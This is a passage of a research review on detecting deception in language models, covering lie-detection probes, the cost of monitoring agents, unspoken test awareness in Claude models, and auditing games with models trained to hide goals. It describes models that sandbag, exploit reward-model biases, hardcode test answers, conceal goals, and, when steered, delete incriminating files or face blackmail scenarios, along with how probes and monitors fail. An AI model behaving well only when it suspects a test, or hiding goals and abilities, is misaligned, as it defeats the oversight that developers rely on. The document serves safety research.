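In nearly all these experiments, researchers instructed or trained the model to misbehave. An instruction to lie is part of the text the model reads, so a probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie. Deliberate training may exaggerate the difference in activations that a probe detects, as Anthropic suspected had happened with its backdoored models. A model that started lying without such instructions or training might leave a fainter or different trace.

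Testing this requires spontaneous lies that researchers can label with confidence, and Smith and colleagues' argument that such labels are scarce still holds. Cooney and colleagues add that the problem is partly circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must detect that belief, so they can build tests only from lies that some method can already expose. This may make every detector look better than it is.

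*Rift* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a probe trained on true and false answers about history scored a perfect 1.000 on geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a game of fiction, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than a general signal for lying.

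Kumar (2026, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*) found that some of this fragility can be fixed. Probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable when the data changed. After training on text in varied styles, they recovered to AUROCs between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The probes had failed because their training data was narrow, not because linear probes are too simple.

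Probe failures are harder to fix when the kind of deception changes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompts used in training. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. Developers can train a specialized probe only for the kinds of deception they anticipate.

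One possible remedy is a more complex probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether reliable detection needs combinations of signals that no single weighted sum can capture. The FIBS results suggest the answer depends on the model. On most of the larger agents in SHADE-Arena, linear probes nearly matched the AUROC of complex ones. On Kimi K3, linear probes reached 0.89, while the two designs that read many tokens and layers together reached 0.98.

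The most direct test of the objection compares instructed lies with trained ones. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to hide something. One kind assumed that every user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and denied knowing the user's gender. To check that the models held these beliefs, the researchers kept only conversations in which the models stated them in their chain of thought. They also gave some of the organisms new tasks to see whether the beliefs influenced their answers.

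The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. Apollo's probe scored 0.85 on lies the model was instructed to tell and 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. A new probe called Did-You-Lie, which reads the model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied, scored 0.81 on instructed lies and 0.65 on trained ones.

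The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons, so these results support the objection less strongly than it first appears. When the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it into the model, Apollo's probe still performed near chance, so it could not detect this type of lie in either case. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

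Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of the same organisms. In the closest comparison they could make, their probes had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The questions and honest examples differed, and they used only one of the two base models, but the comparison still shows that poor results on trained lies came partly from the detectors available at the time.

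The probe did less well on an organism trained to do badly at maths in English and deny it, with an AUROC of only 0.63. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked without any earlier context. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put a maths question and the organism's own answer earlier in the conversation. Their explanation is plausible, but the earlier answer also put evidence of the hidden behaviour into the text, which could by itself have made the lie easier to detect. If researchers can always explain a miss by saying that the model did not believe it was lying, the claim that the probe detects lies becomes hard to disprove.

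The closest example of an unplanted lie in FIBS involves political censorship. Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, though the researchers didn't train them to. The probes separated false from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is evidence against the objection, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers kept only answers that an AI judge considered clearly false or clearly truthful, and a probe might partly detect the official tone of the false ones.

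None of these tests covers a model that learned to lie during training because lying earned a higher reward. Cooney and colleagues trained their model organisms on written examples of the behaviour, and they warn that lies arising at other stages of training may look different inside the network. The closest evidence comes from probes for reward hacking.

Probes therefore detect more than the wording of an instruction, and better training data has removed some of their failures. They remain untested on lies that nobody planted and that no other method can expose. Cooney and colleagues think the weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit, is plausible. They think the strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, is far out of reach. The FIBS results strengthen the case for the weak hope, but a detector that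 misses 60% of lies in a typical model organism can't rule out a hidden goal.

### Ten deceptive steps in a million

Suppose a company's agents take one million steps a day and ten of them are deceptive. With 94% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, the expected numbers are:

deceptive steps caught = 0.94 × 10 = 9.4

false alarms = 0.03 × 999,990 ≈ 30,000

Only about one alarm in 3,200 is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, a day's alarms take 1,000 hours, which would occupy 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The two rates come from the test on hidden-goal denials, not from agents at work, so this calculation only illustrates the problem.

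The company could use a stricter threshold, or have a text monitor check the probe's alarms before a person sees them. The table below shows both options, using rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured on BashArena. The rates for the stricter threshold are from Qwen3.5-397B, and those for the two-stage check are from Kimi K3, where the probe had 92% recall and the text monitor 76%, each at a 1% false-positive rate.

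| Arrangement | Caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with 94% recall, 3% false positives | 9.4 | 30,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Probe with 73% recall, 1% false positives | 7.3 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Probe, then text monitor | 7.0 | 100 | 1 in 15 |

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower recall by an unknown amount. To get about ten false alarms a day, the company would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The BashArena results are too limited to estimate such a low rate reliably, because the runs with Qwen3.5-397B contained only about 105,000 harmless steps, in which this rate would produce about one false alarm.

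The two-stage check reduces the work to a little over three hours a day. But the calculation optimistically assumes that the probe and the text monitor make unrelated mistakes. In BashArena, 610 of the 628 jobs involved a server that the agent could reach only after changing the firewall's settings, and weakening the firewall was also one of the secret side tasks. Both detectors could easily flag the same honest change. If the text monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, a thousand false alarms would remain.

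A probe has more chances to catch a lie, and to raise a false alarm, over a whole session than at a single step. Bad sessions in BashArena averaged 38 steps after the side task began, so a probe that missed one step could still catch another. Qwen's honest sessions averaged 78 steps, and if each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 54% of those sessions would have at least one. In practice false alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but a company that automatically stopped every flagged session would still interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

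### The running cost of a probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues say powerful text monitors are orders of magnitude more expensive to run than their probes. For Qwen3.5-397B, six linear probes together have 24,582 parameters, and the axial probe has about 7.3 million. Qwen itself uses 17 billion parameters per token, and a text monitor of similar size needs comparable compute for each token it processes.

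To judge a step, a text monitor also has to read the transcript up to that point and then write out its reasoning. Unless it could store and reuse its earlier work, it would reread all the previous steps each time, for a total of 3,081 step readings in a 78-step session. The researchers ran their probes on every BashArena step, but to save money they had the outside text monitors score only every fourth step and the last one.

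Using the probes takes some extra computation, because the agent has to process the added question with each of the two prepared answers. For Qwen, the researchers also removed the agent's earlier reasoning before asking the question, so the model had to process the remaining text again. To build each probe, they first ran the model on about 153,000 training transcripts to collect its activations. A developer that replaces its model every few weeks may have to repeat this step each time if the old probe no longer works after the update.

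Because a probe takes little compute, it is most useful as a filter for a text monitor that takes more. With a 3% false-positive rate for the probe, the text monitor would check about 30,000 steps a day instead of a million. At 500 tokens per step, it would produce 15 million tokens a day instead of 500 million. However, the text monitor never checks a deceptive step that the probe missed.

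## Unspoken test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6

In two pre-release audits, Anthropic researchers used models' activations to find out whether the models behaved well because they recognised the tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), they steered the model away from the idea of a test and counted how often it then misbehaved. With Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), they turned activations into text and checked whether that text referred to a test when the model's output did not.

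### Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from "this is a test"

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes what Anthropic believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. The main experiment used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model has been passing its employer's proprietary techniques to students. It reads emails about a compliance scan that could expose this and learns of a maintenance window when it could delete the files without leaving a log.

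Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100 scenarios. But in more than 80 of them it said it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do harm after saying so. Discarding those trials would leave fewer than 20. A model that misbehaved in 3% of such scenarios would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving. With only 20 scenarios, a model that misbehaved in 14% would have the same chance. Discarding trials also works only if the model says so whenever it suspects a test.

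The researchers had reason to doubt that it did. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early checkpoint with the final model, and found that features for fake and fictional content were among those whose activity had grown most on tests of misalignment. On the honeypots, they measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about a test could not have activated the features. The features' activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

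To see whether this recognition affected behaviour, they chose 14 directions in the activations. Ten were features, such as one for suspicious content and one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four, like the probe for sleeper agents, were each the difference between the activations on two short texts. In one pair, the first text said that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second said that it was talking with a user. They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

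Every direction made the model mention a test less often, and some brought misaligned actions back:

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features. The random features reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen ones did and produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the chosen features' effects. The control is less informative about the four directions built from text pairs, because the researchers did not steer with those at a matching strength.

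Anthropic emphasises that even the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the rates were 9% and about 11%, a difference of only two scenarios, which is weak evidence of improvement. The sabotage test is stronger evidence, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of those scenarios and the steered Sonnet 4.5 in only a few percent. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios used in training, which may have made them unusually easy to recognise.

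### Why the misbehaviour came back

Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators. It found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown during training, though it warned that this search was far from conclusive. When steered, the model mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with the scenario, and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

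The company's account is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. A direction might combine recognition of a test with a tendency to behave well, so removing it would weaken both. Steering could also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the scenario about the students, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour. The unsteered model had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, so this suggests that unspoken recognition of the test contributed to the refusal.

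The researchers also checked whether the features were related to behaviour without steering. They sampled ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier checkpoint, which sometimes misbehaved. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, four of the features predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. Recognising a test therefore seems to explain some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not most of it.

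Apollo Research, an outside tester, also could not rule out that test awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, Fortune (2025) reported. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it was withholding the next model's full results on a test suite covering blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. That model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected it to be aware of this even when it didn't say so.

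### How a natural language autoencoder works

By early 2026, counting how often models say they suspect a test had become less informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

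A model may work out that it was in a test only when someone asks, and it may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used a natural language autoencoder to read Opus 4.6's activations from the time it was responding. The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
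2. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer from which the activation came.

Training minimizes the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed activations. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, which gives more reward to descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

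To report how well this works, the researchers compare the error with that of a system that ignores the input and always guesses the average activation:

share of variance recovered = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from guessing the average)

Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.6, 0.2). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for the reconstruction, compared with 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36 for the average. The share recovered is 1 − 0.08/0.36, or about 78%. Across many activations, the autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80%. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder recovered less than those for the two smaller Haiku models.

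This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model was "thinking about" at the end of a text. A penalty during later training kept the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an earlier system built on the same principle identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes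 were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies were using a private code, which is one way the text could mislead. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstructions, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But many of the descriptions' claims were false. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports an accuracy of about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotations or numbers. The researchers therefore look for themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs at several tokens. They could check claims about the text the model had read, but not claims about what the model was thinking.

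Their best evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses comes from a small experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description and steered the model with the resulting difference, as they had done with the rabbit couplet. The model gave odd numbers much more often. This time the edited text did not contain the answer the steering was meant to produce, since neither word names a number. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not occur on Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld add that the model may have responded to the edit as it would to a new instruction, whether or not it held any belief about rewards.

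### What the autoencoder found in Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. In the response that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and did not mention a test. But the autoencoder's text included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

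They then measured how common this was. From each response they picked 50 random tokens, generated a description for each and had an automated grader look for references to a test. They counted a response as aware if the grader found even one reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

By this measure, test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. The autoencoder also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

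These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one reference to a test in 50 sampled tokens is enough to flag a response. If one description in 1,000 wrongly referred to a test, the rule would flag about 5% of ordinary responses. If 1% of the tokens in a response carried real signs of awareness, a sample of 50 would miss them about 60% of the time. The researchers say that the rates are useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

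In the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model stated it, mainly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even when they read the tokens next to an open statement of suspicion, the autoencoder's descriptions did not mention the suspicion.

They sampled tokens because reading every one, they say, is too expensive to be practical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training is also expensive. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

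*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tried to reduce the computation needed by averaging the activations from neighbouring tokens and describing the average. Mossing also worked on the original method. On the small open model Qwen3-8B, averaging helped to reveal that the model had invented a fact, because signs of the invention were present throughout the passage. It made a secret word harder to recover, because signs of the word were concentrated at one point. Signs that a model suspects a test might be either spread out or concentrated, so averaging could make them easier or harder to detect.

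Another possible reason for the missed statements is that each Claude autoencoder read only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Bazzani and Mossing found that their standard autoencoder recovered some secret words better from earlier layers than from the layer they trained it on. A version that read 28 layers at once did better on those words. They also reduced false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

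### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers cannot directly check what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the autoencoder's readings changed too. They first compared tests with real use. They then steered the model using directions that represent a test. On all six evaluations they tried, the readings rose when they steered towards these directions and fell when they steered away from them.

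For the third check, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone asking which compound they had just made in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The steering check is partly circular. If a direction for "test" is added and the description then mentions "test", that mainly shows that the verbalizer can decode the direction. Steering the opposite way reduced the readings, which is more informative because it shows that the original readings depended on something already in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that all three changes would also affect a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. A model could represent that a question looks like an exam without concluding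 that someone is testing it.

That objection is strongest for capability benchmarks, which look like exams. It is weaker in the blackmail case, where the description referred to a scenario built to manipulate the model. But that was a specific claim in a single description, and the method often gets such claims wrong.

### Independent attempts to detect unspoken awareness

To try to establish when a model silently recognises a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it did so, without discussing the test in its reasoning. When they told the trained model that it was being evaluated, it added the symbol to 94% of answers on a set of harmful requests, compared with 5% without that statement. When they told it that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset.

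They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They tested ten linear probes, the Jacobian Lens and activation oracles. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely later on, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. Across four datasets, the best version of each method reached a median AUROC of 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the oracles. On one dataset, all three were close to chance.

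Their results also bear on the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. One probe used a direction built from contrasting prompts, much like Anthropic's text pairs. On the harmful requests, the model wrote the symbol 5% of the time without steering, 41% when steered one way along this direction, and 0.2% when steered the other way. But as a detector, the probe was no better than chance on three of the four datasets. It did well on the fourth, where the first word of the prompt was almost enough to identify the right answer. So steering along a direction can change whether a model treats a prompt as a test, even if the direction doesn't detect when the model does so without steering.

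The model organism may not represent the kind of awareness that matters most for safety tests. It responded to prompts that looked like exam questions, such as multiple choice, but hardly ever to suspicious scenarios. In a set of scenarios that included blackmail, it wrote the symbol 0.2% of the time, and telling it that it was being evaluated barely changed that rate. The researchers also did not test natural language autoencoders.

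Other results are more encouraging. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. When they resampled the written reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test, the models still used more type hints in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Probes trained on examples without code distinguished tests from real use with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

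*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models, although more than 93.9% of the responses contained no sign of awareness. These two studies examined whether activations differ between tests and real use, while Donnelly and colleagues asked whether the model had recognised a particular prompt as a test. The second question is harder, and a developer needs the answer to decide which results to discard.

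### Recognising a test is not the same as acting on it

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B in which suppressing test awareness left the model's self-preservation score almost unchanged, while strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. So awareness could improve this model's behaviour, but its normal level of awareness seems to have made little difference. Anthropic likewise reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

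The autoencoder's descriptions can't show which of these cases applies. Bazzani and Mossing tested a similar question by giving Qwen3-8B a misleading hint about a multiple-choice answer. When the model answered wrongly, they removed the hint to see whether the answer changed, and had a judge predict the result from the autoencoder's description. The judge's predictions improved early in the autoencoder's training, but further training and a better autoencoder design did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Researchers can find that out only by changing the circumstances, either by steering the model or by making the test more realistic.

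Even when awareness changes behaviour, the motive may not be deceptive. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B with features for flattery raised its test awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming. A model could recognise a test and pass it to please researchers, to hide its intentions, or because the test reminded it of its principles.

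A developer who finds unspoken awareness therefore has reason to give a good test result less weight and to repeat the test in a more realistic form, but this finding alone is not evidence that the model is deceptive or has a hidden goal. Anthropic found unspoken awareness in Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. For Opus 4.6, the autoencoder revealed unspoken awareness during the audit, but the paper with the rates for all 16 evaluations appeared in May 2026, three months after the model's system card. Anthropic then still described routine checks of this kind as a plan for future audits.

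## Audits of models trained to hide a goal

In an alignment audit, investigators check whether a model has a goal its developers did not intend. They don't know what the goal might be, so they can't train a probe on examples of it. To test whether audits work, researchers play versions of Olah's auditing game, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group has to find it.

### A chatbot trained to exploit its grader

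Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around Claude 3.5 Haiku. During a chatbot's training, a second AI called a reward model scores the chatbot's answers to approximate human judgments. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about those mistakes could use it to earn high scores for bad answers. The researchers gave Haiku the goal of earning high scores in this way.

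Researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. They used a language model to generate documents about these biases, then trained Haiku on the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who audited a version of the same model in 2026, report that the documents described a fictitious University of Oxford study. Finally, the researchers trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers, leaving out the other five.

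The researchers left five of the 52 behaviours out of Haiku's practice so that they could distinguish a goal from a set of habits. The behaviours had nothing in common except that Haiku had learned that reward models favour them. After training, Haiku also showed behaviours it had never practised, so the researchers concluded that it was aiming for a high score. Haiku admitted this freely at first, but they then trained it to hide its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

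Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. Only three of the four could search a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

All three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. In the fastest team, one researcher found the documents about reward models after 90 minutes. Once a team had these documents, it could read the biases listed in them or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

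The teams also learned a lot from the model's behaviour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer in the form of private notes about what not to mention, it sometimes continued that it should not mention reward models. Anthropic's researchers also had the model write both sides of a conversation. It had been trained to keep its goal secret only on the assistant's side, and as the user it eventually asked a question about the core of its own behaviour.

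Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison between teams, since it involved only four teams and one model. The cause of the fault was also unusually easy to recognise, because a small set of documents explained all of it. A goal that a model learned from being rewarded for the wrong things might not appear in any document.

### What interpretability added to the training data

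The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. They gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of these features was most active on training documents about biases in reward models, which led the team to the model's hidden goal.

The researchers were astonished at first because they seemed to have extracted something the model knew and was hiding. They then entered the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query, and it found the incriminating documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so finding the documents did not require access to the model's internals.

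The autoencoder was more useful when the auditors started from a strange answer, such as the omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model biases, and switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. A text search can't establish this because it doesn't show whether the documents it finds influenced the answer.

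In later audits of the same model, AI agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the data used for the model, including the fictitious study. They failed when the autoencoder's training data left out those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report both results from work that preceded their paper.

### Audits by agents with natural language autoencoders

AI agents can repeat an auditing game many times with different tools, whereas human teams can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the 2025 game. They trained a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, and a sparse autoencoder, both on general data that did not mention the fictitious study.

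Agents using the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Access to the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting all the behaviours.

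This is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can replace the training data in such an audit, but it has two important weaknesses. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they trained autoencoders on a layer two thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The natural language autoencoder also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it contained some knowledge of the documents even though its own training data contained none.

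When agents could search the early training data, which contained the documents, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it gave no benefit. They did worse when they could search all the training data. They seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training and spent most of their time searching the data from those stages.

### Fifty-six models and a disappointing average

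In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much wider range of faults. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One had the model imitate answers that kept the behaviour secret, and the other also penalized it for confessing. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

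The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With only a chat interface, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time. Five were white-box tools: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer of the network already favours. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

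| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | 3.8 points lower |

Across all 56 models, these gains and losses nearly cancel out. Much of the harm came from steering the model towards honesty, which reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about three points above the chat-only agent. White-box tools did help, but only slightly and only on some of the models.

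The best black-box tool reached 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, the target model continued them as plain text outside the chat format, and the agent read the results. The technique gave no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used the tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce useful evidence that the agent ignores, misreads or can't turn into the right guess. One model wrote code that returned the expected answers to programming tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty caused a different problem, because they often admitted to faults they didn't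 have and the agents investigated those instead.

Seeing a relevant feature sometimes greatly improved the agent's success rate. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific legislation. The chat-only agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. Activation oracles raised the number of successes to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

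### Five models, three of them innocent

Every model in these games had a planted fault, so an auditor could not be wrong to suspect one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an auditor could wrongly accuse a model, because only some of the models sandbagged, or hid an ability by doing badly on purpose. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify the two that were sandbagging.

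The red team gave the models code names. Cedar, based on Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a much weaker model on most tests unless a password came before the prompt. Oak did so only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. The other three did not hide their abilities, but the red team made them look odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

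In the first phase, the blue team worked for 160 person-hours and classified only one model correctly: Oak, which they suspected of sandbagging. They thought each of the innocent models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and they reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging.

The blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. It also ran deception probes based on Apollo's design, which correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model. Following the probes would have somewhat improved the team's answers overall, but they also reacted to the distracting behaviours. The red team had chosen double negatives because it had already seen them trigger false alarms in such probes. The blue team had conflicting evidence and no way to check the probes on these models, so it did not rely on them.

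In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. After they trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply, and their estimate that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. They also cleared Maple. But they ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, which would probably have exposed it, and they no longer flagged it as sandbagging. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

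In later tests, training on one correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the training as a remedy for sandbagging rather than as a way to detect it. A developer can train a model on a few correct answers and then measure how dangerous it could be, without first deciding whether it was hiding anything.

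### Why the success rates differ

An audit's success seems to depend more on how the model learned its fault than on which tool the auditors use. The 2025 model was trained on documents explaining its own behaviour, as were half the models tested by Sheshadri and colleagues. When those models were also trained not to confess, but only by imitation, the best black-box tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. For models that learned the fault from conversations instead and were also penalized for confessing, no tool improved on the chat-only agent by more than 2.1 percentage points.

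Cedar is a more extreme case because the red team trained it to copy a weaker model's output probabilities. It may therefore have no internal representation of sandbagging for a tool to detect. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model that reasoned about its own strategy might be easier to catch. Such a model could also be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

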